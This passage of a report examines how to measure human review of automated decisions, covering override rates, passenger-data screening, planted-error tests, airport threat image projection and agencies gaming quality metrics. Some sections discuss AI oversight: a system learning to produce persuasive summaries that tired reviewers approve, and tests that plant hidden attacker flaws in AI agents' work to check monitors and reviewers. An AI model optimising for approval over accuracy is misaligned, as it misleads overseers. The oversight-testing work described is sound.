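The careful reviewers remove 80% of the wrong decisions, while the careless ones reduce 10,000 wrong decisions by ten. The net benefit of review is the number of corrections minus the number of mistaken overrides, but the override rate is based on their sum.

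An inspector can tell the two agencies apart by re-examining a sample of overrides. About 90% of the careful reviewers' overrides would be right, compared with half of the careless reviewers'. To find errors that reviewers approved, the inspector also has to sample approvals. In 200 approved cases from each agency, she would expect to find about 18 errors at the one with careless reviewers and probably none or one at the other.

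The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. By overriding the other 5%, they could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors if it were wrong in 20% of cases, but all of them if it were wrong in 3%. So the 95% rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove automation bias.

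An organisation can raise its override rate by having staff overrule the software in cases that hardly matter, or by counting spelling corrections as changes. It can lower the rate by having staff adjust the data before the software calculates a result, as some Polish clerks did.

### Air-passenger screening

Reviewers of air-passenger data reject far more of what their software flags. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with patterns, such as routes that drug traffickers often use. Staff must review every match before passing it to the police or customs.

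In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after review, according to the European Commission (2020). For every million passengers, staff therefore reviewed about 5,900 and discarded about 4,800. More recent figures come from Germany, where the federal government answers parliamentary questions about the system every year or so. The table combines its replies for 2024 (*Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland*, 2025) and 2025 (*Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, 2026) with earlier figures from the blog post *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021).

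| Place and year | Flagged by software | Kept after review | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 matches | 1,960 | 98% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 59% |

The drop in Germany from 98% to 58% may reflect a change in how matches are counted, rather than better software or less strict staff. Airlines send data about the same passenger several times, and each record can produce a match. In 2025 the German system processed 628 million records about 177 million passengers. The recent figures group repeated matches for one passenger and flight into a single case, while the 2019 figure may count every match separately.

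Staff can discard so many matches partly because many errors are easy to see. The software often flags someone who merely shares a name with a wanted person, and the booking data frequently lack a date of birth. A reviewer who finds the date elsewhere can tell whether the two are the same person.

This is good evidence that people do not approve everything, but it does not show that they catch most of the false matches. Suppose staff discard 810 of every 1,000 matches. If 810 were false, staff may have caught them all and passed on 190 people whom the police wanted to check. If 900 were false and staff caught 90% of them, they would also have discarded 810, but 90 of the 190 matches they passed on would be false.

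To tell these apart, the units need to know what happened after they passed on a match. The European Commission found that the police in some countries told them little, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. In Germany, officers met the wanted person 12,819 times in 2025 after a referral about a person. This figure is not a success rate, because some passengers book a flight and never take it. The German federal government has no analysis of the results of 76,204 other referrals, which concerned objects.

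The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) nevertheless treats the small share of passengers passed on as a sign that the system is well targeted. It also concedes that countries did not report in a standard way, which makes their statistics unsuitable for hard quantitative analysis. Staff do not review the 99.4% of passengers whom the software did not flag, so the figures don't show how many wanted people it missed.

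A unit could easily make its reviewers look more vigilant by loosening the name matching. If this added 1,000 obviously false matches to the 1,000 in the example, staff would discard 1,810 of 2,000, or 90.5%, without getting any better at the difficult cases.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the system, provided that people review the matches. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, notes that the court itself cited a figure of five out of six flagged people being flagged wrongly. EDRi considers this ample proof that the method is unsuitable. Much depends on how a false match affects the traveller. If a clerk discards it within a minute, she may never notice, although an official has looked at her travel plans for no good reason.

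The court also required countries to give staff clear and objective criteria for verifying a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. An inspector could use such criteria to check whether staff had decided correctly in a sample of discarded and confirmed matches.

### Review time

Review time is the time between opening a case and deciding it. It is most useful when it is too short for anyone to have read the case, like the 1.2 seconds at Cigna. Comparing times across cases can reveal more than an average. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. It suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers take longer over complex cases. A clerk who spends four minutes on both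 a one-page file and a fifty-page file is probably not reading the longer one.

Another proposed measure is how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. In a welfare office, this could mean counting how often clerks open the payroll records before they approve a large cut to someone's benefits.

All of these figures are easy to inflate. An office can disable the "approve" button for five minutes, and a clerk can leave the file open while she does something else. She can also open ten files at once, so the same five minutes count ten times. An inspector can catch some of this by adding up the times. For example, a clerk who logs 60 ten-minute reviews in an eight-hour day has recorded ten hours of work. But the total will look right if she waits five minutes in front of each file without reading it.

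A short review can be a good one. An experienced clerk may spot a wrong date of birth immediately, and requiring her to wait would only reduce the number of cases she could check.

### Reversals on appeal

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that an appeal body changes. Appeals can expose errors that no reviewer could have found in the file, because the person affected often knows something the agency doesn't. The woman in the first example knows she never worked for the employer in the payroll record.

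But few people appeal, and those who do are not typical. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 1% of the others do, there will be 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. Even if the appeal body decides every one correctly, the figures mislead:

- The body reverses 50 of 140 appealed decisions, or 36%, which is far above the true error rate of 10%.
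- It reverses 50 of all 10,000 refusals, or 0.5%, which is far below it.

An inspector could work out the true error rate only if she knew how likely people in each group were to appeal. That likelihood depends on factors that have little to do with review, such as whether people understand the decision letter, can afford to wait and know someone who can help. If people from one group appeal less often, errors against them are less visible. Hardly anyone appeals a mistake in their own favour, so the reversal rate misses almost all wrong approvals.

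The agency can improve its figures without improving its reviewers' work. If it makes the appeal form so hard to find that only a fifth as many people in each group appeal, reversals fall from 50 to 10, though the reversal rate stays at 36%. If it instead concedes 40 of the justified appeals before a hearing, those applicants get their money, and the appeal body reverses only 10 of the remaining 100 cases, which lowers the rate to 10%.

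An agency that makes appeals easier will get more reversals and may look worse, so an inspector who sees reversals rise should check whether more people were able to appeal before concluding that review has declined.

### Agreement between reviewers

If two people decide the same cases, an inspector can calculate how often they agree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear, that one reviewer is using different standards, or that the cases are hard. Agreement is less informative, because two clerks who approve everything will always agree and catch no errors.

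Even random decisions can produce high agreement when overrides are rare. If two clerks each override 2% of cases at random, they both approve 96.04% of them and both override 0.04%, so they agree in 96.08%. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The random clerks would have a kappa of about zero. If they agreed in 98% of cases instead, their kappa would be about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa does not measure accuracy, because two clerks who make the same mistakes can have a kappa of 1.

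How often reviewers agree can also depend on whether the second reviewer sees the first decision. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check an important decision. Either one person decides and another confirms or challenges the result, or both decide without knowing what the other thinks. An agency that switches from independent decisions to confirmation will probably record more agreement, because the second clerk can follow the first. When the Baltimore officer signed two reviews of the same ticket, the second was unlikely to contradict the first.

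### The EDPS's proposals

The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has made the main official proposals for measuring review. Its 2025 briefing defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By this standard, recording many reviews achieves nothing if the decisions would have been just as good without them.

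The EDPS concludes that there is an urgent need for standard metrics of how well people detect and correct errors. It also discusses the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of tests of human oversight and disclose whether reviewers themselves rely on AI.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns some of this into practical questions. EU institutions can use it to check whether they:

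- define performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often staff override the system
- record and analyse every override
- measure how quickly staff respond
- document how often they agree with each other
- give affected people an accessible way to appeal
- audit a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative decisions.

The checklist covers all four indicators and goes further by mentioning error detection, which is close to the catch rate. It also recommends planted errors, which could show what reviewers miss. But it does not define the error detection rate or suggest an acceptable value. An institution could divide the errors it found by all its decisions, or by an estimate of all the errors, and get very different results. The checklist is a self-assessment that the EDPS says it did not design as a formal compliance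 tool.

The recommended maximum workload for each shift could give reviewers more time. To show why this matters, the 2025 briefing cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. But a maximum can also become a target, as seems to have happened with the limit of 100 slides a day in American laboratories.

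The checklist also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention is deficient and should not go into use until its problems are fixed. This is sensible, but it makes the override rate an awkward performance indicator, because an institution may take a high rate as a sign of bad software and a low rate as a sign of inattentive reviewers. Managers then have a reason to discourage overrides if they want to keep the software, or to encourage them if they want to prove that staff are vigilant.

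The ICO's *Human review*, the British regulator's audit guidance, gives organisations somewhat more to commit to in advance. It tells them to write down their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error rate. They must also log every override with the reasons for it. On its own, that rule could recreate the Polish arrangement, in which only disagreement required extra writing. But the ICO also expects reviewers to record what they considered in reaching their final decision, so approval would also take some effort. Organisations still choose their own targets, so two could meet the guidance with very different error rates.

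### When oversight metrics become targets

Mitchell and colleagues recommend monitoring reviewers but point out that the measures they propose are also subject to Goodhart's law. They also call such monitoring workplace surveillance, because an employer could use data collected for spotting tired reviewers to judge their performance. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to produce the figures her manager wants.

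Combining several indicators does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. To get good figures, its manager tells clerks to keep every file open for five minutes and override every fiftieth case, whatever it contains. A colleague confirms each decision, and the appeal form is hard to find. The agency can now report a 2% override rate, five-minute reviews, almost complete agreement between reviewers and few reversals on appeal. But if the errors are spread evenly, the clerks correct 200 of them and overturn 1,800 correct decisions, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 10,000 to 11,600.

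Few managers would go that far, and an inspector who read some of the overrides would soon notice.

AI systems can also adapt to reviewers' approval, because developers often train them on people's reactions to their output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat every approval as a success, a system may learn to produce confident summaries that tired reviewers accept quickly. The override rate would then fall because the output had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The researchers describe this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured how often it occurs. They propose checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

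An agency can still use these indicators to decide which cases to examine, and they are probably more reliable when nobody's pay depends on them. A sudden fall in review time proves little on its own, but it is a good reason to examine fifty files.

### What counts as human involvement in a code change?

Some organisations publish much broader figures. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Researchers who worry about a gradual loss of human control might want to track such a figure from year to year, but they would need to know exactly what the company had counted.

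The word "steer" could cover an engineer who designs a change and repeatedly corrects the AI, or one who types a single sentence and accepts the result. If engineers moved from the first to the second over three years, the figure could stay at 88% while their influence shrank. A useful series would report separately how many changes people wrote, edited, directed in detail, requested or only approved.

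What counts in the denominator can change the figure just as much. Suppose people contribute to 880 of 1,000 changes in one year. The next year they do the same work, but the AI also makes 1,000 small formatting changes by itself. The share falls from 88% to 44%, although people have as much influence over the important code as before. The company would have to say whether it counts abandoned changes and experiments, how it treats one large change split into twenty small ones, and whether it gives more weight to more important code.

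"Needed" is the hardest word to define. A company that requires an engineer to approve every change could report 100% human involvement, but that would only describe its policy. It could measure how often people were needed by taking a random sample of tasks, letting the AI finish a copy of each without help, and having engineers judge whether the result was fit to use. It would have to use the same kinds of tasks and standard every year. Otherwise, the share of tasks that needed a person could fall because the tasks had become easier or the engineers less demanding, even if the AI had not improved.

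## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind second decisions

An agency can estimate its catch rate with planted errors, which are test cases with a known wrong output, or with blind second decisions on real cases. A badly run test of either kind can make careless reviewers look good.

### How to plant an error

Suppose the welfare office wants to know whether its clerks would notice a payroll record that belongs to someone other than the applicant. A tester copies a closed case in which the applicant qualified for help, changes the personal details, and swaps in the payroll record of a person with the same name but a different date of birth. She adds the recommendation and reason code the software would produce and puts the case into a clerk's queue on an ordinary day. The clerks know the office runs such tests, but not when or with which cases.

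The tester records a catch if the clerk overrides the refusal and a miss if he approves it. After a miss, the system must automatically stop the letter and remove the case from the office's files and statistics. Because a careful clerk might also phone the employer or look the applicant up in another register, the tester has to prepare any evidence he could look up and step in before he contacts anyone outside. The EDPS checklist recommends planted errors only where they would neither affect individuals nor impair the reviewers' work.

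The tester also needs to check how often clerks reject correct outputs, because a clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* describes 28 radiologists who read the same 200 breast X-rays with known diagnoses. On average they found 84% of the cancers but raised false alarms in 36% of their readings of healthy women.

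### How many tests are enough

If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the usual approximate 95% interval for their true catch rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 50% to 70%. If they catch 18 of 30, the interval is roughly 42% to 78%, so they could be missing most errors or catching more than three-quarters of them. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side, the tester needs about 370 planted errors.

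An office's average catch rate is also a poor guide to any one clerk's. If 20 clerks share 100 planted errors, each gets five. If a clerk catches three, the Wilson interval, a formula better suited to small samples, gives a range of 23% to 88% for that clerk's true catch rate. The tester needs about 80 planted errors per clerk to have an 80% chance of telling a clerk who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60%. If one case in fifty is planted, each clerk has to review about 4,000 cases to see that many.

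The 28 radiologists each read about 30 images with cancer, and their detection rates ranged from 63% to 97%. If they had all been equally skilled, chance alone could have produced rates from about 70% to 97%, so the lowest scorer was probably a weaker reader, but the highest may only have been lucky.

Rare types of error cause the same difficulty. If mistaken identity accounts for 5% of errors, 100 planted errors in realistic proportions include only five such cases. The tester can plant more of them, but must then weight the results to match the real proportions. Suppose 90% of real errors are wrong income figures, of which clerks catch 80%, and 10% are mistaken identities, of which they catch 20%. The true catch rate is 74%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of each type would give 50%, and a test with only income errors would give 80%. Whoever chooses the mix of errors can therefore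 influence the measured catch rate.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for more than 20 years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test and removes the picture, and she examines the bag again. This tests how well she searches, not how well she reviews a software recommendation, so the results may not fully apply to clerks.

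*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. But a screener whose score on projected items was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item. The scores therefore help to tell strong screeners from weak ones, although a score of 90% does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real items.

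Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests a fair comparison between screeners requires. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. When a low score has consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. To raise reliability from *r*₁ to *r*₂, the number of tests must grow by a factor of

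*k* = *r*₂(1 − *r*₁) ÷ [*r*₁(1 − *r*₂)]

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.9 times as many tests. In the first half-year of the data, reaching 0.9 took 357 tests per screener, close to the average of 345 that screeners took in six months. By the last half-year it took 728, more than any screener had taken. The number rose because screeners had become so good at finding the projected items that most scores were near the top, where small differences are hard to distinguish from luck.

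The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each and replaced at least 10% of them a year. A screener who took 345 tests every six months would have taken 2,760 in four years, so she would have seen many pictures more than once.

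Some test images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of these images and judged about a third to contain visible flaws or unrealistic situations. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

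This seems to have inflated the scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 of the images to 83 screeners. The screeners found badly aligned items more easily, and the researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Flaws appeared in about 45% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 7% of the images of bags, so an airport can avoid most of them by projecting threats into bags. A welfare office could check its planted cases by asking a few clerks who will not take the test to tell them from real ones.

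### Do planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Airports also project threats because people tend to miss rare targets. Even experts do this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, readers of breast X-rays missed cancers when 1% of the cases contained one, but found the same cancers when half of the cases did. A short test packed with planted errors will therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. An office can avoid this by planting a few errors throughout the year, so that it tests reviewers under normal conditions.

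It is less clear that planting errors makes people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare objects. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

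Feedback may even do harm. *When experience does not promote expertise* studied people who compare faces with identity documents, including security professionals, and found that feedback contributed to errors when fake IDs were rare. This may be because nearly all the feedback confirmed that accepting a document was right. The evidence therefore supports using planted errors to measure attention more than using them to improve it.

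Planted errors can also show when reviewers' attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study in which screeners under a high workload found 2% fewer projected threats after ten minutes, and the decline steepened as the shift went on. A manager could use such figures to schedule breaks.

### Deciding the same case again

A blind second decision tests reviewers on errors the software actually made. The agency draws a random sample of all automated decisions, both approvals and refusals, and removes the software's output and the first reviewer's decision from each file. A second official then decides the case as though it were new. She must be able to phone the employer or consult other records, because otherwise she would repeat any mistake already in the file.

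If the second reviewer's blind decision matches the final one, the agency usually leaves the case alone. If it doesn't, a third person or a panel decides who was right. The agency can then count the wrong outputs the first reviewer corrected, the wrong ones he approved, and the correct ones he changed.

Blind second decisions take much more work than planting errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 1,000 cases contains only about 20 errors. If reviewers corrected 12 of these, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 39% to 81%. To include about 100 errors, the agency has to sample 5,000 cases, which takes 1,250 hours at 15 minutes each.

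The second official also misses errors. Suppose reviewers corrected 60 of those 100 errors and approved the other 40. If the second official notices all 40, the agency correctly calculates a catch rate of 60%. If she notices 32, the agency knows of only 92 errors and calculates 65%. If she notices 12, it calculates 83%. Careless second decisions make the reviewers look better, as careless rechecks of slides do in cervical screening. To estimate what both people missed, the panel can examine some cases where they agreed, and a tester can plant errors in the second official's queue too.

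Even when two specialists review every case, they can miss many problems. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* uses a simulated data set for a breast screening programme in which two radiologists evaluate each of 18,421 X-rays. The radiologists diagnosed 68 of the 105 cancers. The other 37 were missed or were found between screening rounds, and some of those may not have been visible when the X-ray was taken.

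### When there is no agreed right answer

There is a correct answer to whether an applicant's income is above the limit, but there may not be one to whether she is fit for work, and two competent officials can disagree about her fitness without either having made a mistake.

The agency can measure how often officials disagree with each other by having two additional officials decide some cases separately. If they disagree in 10% of cases, it is not alarming that they also disagree with the software in 10%.

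The panel should see both decisions and the reasons for them, but not who or what made each one. It can then separate decisions that broke a rule or got a fact wrong from decisions that a reasonable official could have made. Suppose the second officials disagree with the software in 100 cases, and the panel finds 50 clear errors and 50 matters of judgement. If the first reviewers overrode 40 of the clear errors and 15 of the others, their catch rate is 80% when only clear errors count, but 55% when every disagreement counts as an error. An agency that publishes both figures shows how much its catch rate depends on opinion. A tester who plants errors can avoid this ambiguity by using only mistakes that everyone would recognise once they saw the evidence, but the test then doesn't measure how reviewers handle difficult judgements.

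### Comparing planted errors with the machine's own

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 article on software security, proposes tracking a reviewer's attention by the share of planted errors she catches over time and by how her override rate compares with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

That conclusion is sound only if the clerk has reviewed enough cases. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a clerk who catches 60% of its errors and never overrides a correct decision has a 55% chance of making no overrides in 50 cases. The chance falls to about 5% over 250 cases.

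Comparing the indicators can reveal when reviewers recognise planted errors as tests. Suppose clerks catch 60% of planted errors, and blind second decisions put the software's error rate at 2%. If the clerks caught real errors equally often, they would override at least 1.2% of outputs. If they override only 0.3%, they caught at most 15% of the real errors, so the planted ones must have been easier to find or easy to recognise as tests.

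The article also defines a ratio that measures this gap:

miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently

In the example, the ratio is at least 85% ÷ 40%, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean reviewers find the machine's errors no harder to spot than other people's. The ratio can also be high because reviewers miss the same things the machine misses, for instance after reading its explanation first.

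Nobody has tested this set of indicators as a whole. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment and presents its main claims as hypotheses. One hypothesis is that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of bounded automated actions catches more errors than having people approve each action. This would be refuted if people who approve every action kept catching the same share of errors as volume rose. The airport data support using planted errors to compare people, but they don't include a machine's error rate or the screeners' false alarms.

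In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, in the work of the AI agents they use for research. The companies would report the share of these flaws that gets past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people, and count how many the people override. Pistillo and colleagues note that their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

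Such a test needs to cover the whole process. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If the software flags 90% of planted flaws, later filters pass one in ten of those to a person, and she recognises 80% of the flaws she sees, the company catches only 7.2% of the planted flaws. A test of the person alone would give a catch rate of 80%.

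### Cost and strain on staff

Planted errors use up review time. The welfare office's clerks can properly examine 200 refusals a month. If 20 of these are planted, they examine 20 fewer real ones, which would contain one error on average. The office gets 240 tests a year, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about six points. That seems worthwhile for an office that otherwise doesn't know how many errors its clerks miss, but a very small office may do better to pool its results with others.

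The strain on staff depends largely on what managers do with the scores. At American airports, screeners who find less than a target percentage of projected threats in a month must take extra training. The target is secret, but suppose it is 80%, and a screener who finds 85% of threats in the long run takes 20 tests a month. She will fall short by bad luck in 17% of months, and has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

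Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the scores. This gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a test image instead of signs of a weapon, and the bonus that Yin and colleagues proposed for planted errors could have the same effect. An agency can reduce both problems by judging individuals only on long records and using short-term results to examine workloads, training and the software.

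### Who should run the tests

The people being tested and their managers have an interest in a good result. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat covert tests of airport screeners that local staff had been running at 40 airports. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. The local testers had often relied on people whom screeners might recognise, such as employees of other agencies at the airport. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after the TSA confronted local managers with the findings.

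Some airport staff cheated on undercover tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that between August 2003 and May 2004, staff there followed undercover testers on foot and with surveillance cameras, and described them to the checkpoints before the testers arrived. The practice ended when a control room employee refused to take part.

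A test can also lapse without anyone cheating. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports sent in no data on projected threats in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had switched the system off because it did not work with new X-ray machines. The TSA also had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

For the results to be trusted, someone outside the agency and the software vendor should choose the planted errors, decide when to insert them, keep the answers and calculate the catch rate. The agency still has to help, because only its staff can make sure a planted case never reaches a real applicant. Britain divides the work in a similar way at its airports, where the contractor QinetiQ creates the threat items and checks the finished images on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry. An outside tester can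 go easy on an agency that decides whether to renew its contract, so it is safer for the regulator to hire and pay the tester.

Test results also have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2025 the inspector general for the US Department of Homeland Security sent undercover teams through airport checkpoints and found serious weaknesses. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026, about four months after the final report, the inspector general was still waiting for the TSA to say whether it agreed with the findings.

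## Writing review rules that are harder to game

The benefit agency in the earlier model makes a million automated decisions a year, gets 20,000 of them wrong and pays for 30,000 hours of review. Under a sign-off rule, its reviewers have 108 seconds per case and catch 1,165 errors. A legislator could replace that rule with a cap on each reviewer's workload, a minimum catch rate, review of all high-stakes cases plus a random sample of the rest, or unannounced audits by outsiders. If the agency can't hire more staff, each rule changes only which cases its staff examine and for how long.

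### Four rules for one agency

| Rule | What the agency does with 30,000 hours | Errors caught | Gaming it hinders | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 cases per reviewer per hour | Reviews 360,000 cases for 5 minutes each | 3,625 | Rushed reviews | Slow token reviews, idle staff counted as reviewers |
| Catch rate of 90% in reviewed cases | Reviews up to 138,000 cases for 13 minutes each | 2,490 | Token reviews | Reviewing very few cases, easy tests |
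| All 100,000 high-stakes cases and 5% of the rest | Reviews 145,000 cases for about 12 minutes each | 2,573 | Neglect of serious cases | Narrow definitions of "high-stakes" |
| Unannounced outside audits | Chooses its own review rate | Up to 3,625 with random selection | False records, reclassified cases | Tip-offs, tidied files |

The cap works this well only if the law also lets the agency leave the other 640,000 decisions unreviewed. If the sign-off rule stays in force, the agency has to let cases pile up, automate less or reclassify some decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends deciding in advance whether the organisation will slow the system down, pause its less important work or add reviewers when it reaches the limit. A cap also can't make clerks read the cases, because they can wait out the time. The EDPS checklist combines a workload limit with a ban on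 other duties during review, so that an agency can't count hours its reviewers spent answering the phone as review time.

An agency can meet a minimum catch rate by examining 1,000 cases carefully and ignoring the rest. If the rule instead covered all the software's errors, including those in cases nobody opened, catching 90% of them would take about 217,000 hours, seven times what the agency has.

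A catch rate can also fall when the software improves. If reviewers catch 80% of 10,000 obvious errors and 20% of 10,000 subtle ones, they catch 50% overall. An update that removes all the obvious errors cuts the catch rate to 20%, although the number of wrong decisions that reach applicants drops from 10,000 to 8,000. A regulator should therefore also look at how many errors remain after review.

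Reviewers catch fewer errors under the third rule than under the cap, but about 1,775 of the errors they catch are in high-stakes cases, such as decisions to end someone's benefits. With the cap and random selection, they would catch only about 360 errors in such cases. The 5% sample also lets the agency estimate how many errors get through elsewhere. But a manager could avoid reviews by splitting one large benefit cut into several small ones that each fall below the threshold.

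Outside auditors can expose invented entries and reclassified cases if they copy the full decision log themselves. Counting wrong decisions is a harder way to tell good review from bad. In the example, 1.88% of decisions remain wrong after review under the sign-off rule and 1.64% under the cap. Measuring either rate to within 0.12 percentage points, half the difference between the two, takes about 43,000 blind second decisions, or 10,800 hours at 15 minutes each. Planting a few hundred errors would take far less work and would show whether reviewers are paying attention.

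### Volume floors, measured quality or prior approval

The best argument for a simple volume floor is that people tend to stop reviewing when they don't have to. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask permission before it runs a command, but users can turn these prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. A regulator can also enforce a floor from the first day using only a log, and the floor requires the agency to keep some reviewers on its payroll.

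The main difficulty is that people can meet a floor without reviewing anything. Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. Most of those commands were probably safe, but Anthropic suspects that many users clicked without reading. A low floor does less harm. With a 10% floor, the benefit agency's reviewers would have 18 minutes per case and would catch more errors than under the sign-off rule.

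Others would regulate measured quality and let the agency decide how to achieve it. This rewards correct decisions directly, and an agency that knows where its errors are can concentrate its staff there. But an agency with money at stake has a reason to influence the measurement.

This happened in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who is eligible. Their own quality-control staff check a sample of those decisions and report an error rate. The federal government used to pay bonuses to the states with the lowest rates and those with the most improved rates. The measure covers all eligibility decisions, automated or not.

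In a 2017 settlement, Wisconsin's health department admitted that it had manipulated these checks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. On a consultant's instructions, it gave extra scrutiny to cases in which its staff had found an error, aiming to overturn the finding or drop the case. Staff asked beneficiaries leading questions and discouraged some from cooperating so that the department could drop their cases. The department received bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011 that it was not entitled to. Virginia paid over $7 million in a similar settlement.

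Rechecking only the cases marked as errors can lower an error rate considerably. If staff check 1,000 cases and find 60 errors, the rate is 6%. If they recheck those 60 and decide that 20 were not errors, it falls to 4%. Each of the 20 corrections might be justified, but staff might also have found 20 missed errors if they had rechecked the other 940 cases as carefully.

The problem may have been widespread. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that eight states had error rates of 1.16% or lower in fiscal 2014, and that seven of them had been clients of the same consultancy, though this does not prove that they cheated. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme, suspended its annual error-rate reports after identifying concerns in 2014.

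Congress has since made errors more expensive for states. From fiscal 2028, a state with an error rate of at least 6% but below 8% must pay 5% of its SNAP benefits, which the federal government has always paid in full, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe nothing at 5.9% and $50 million at 6%. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026).

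OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that an error rate of at least 13.34% in 2026 could delay a state's payments until fiscal 2030. A state that expects 13% could therefore save money by making more mistakes. But many states plan to assign more staff to eliminating errors, so the pressure may bring real improvements too.

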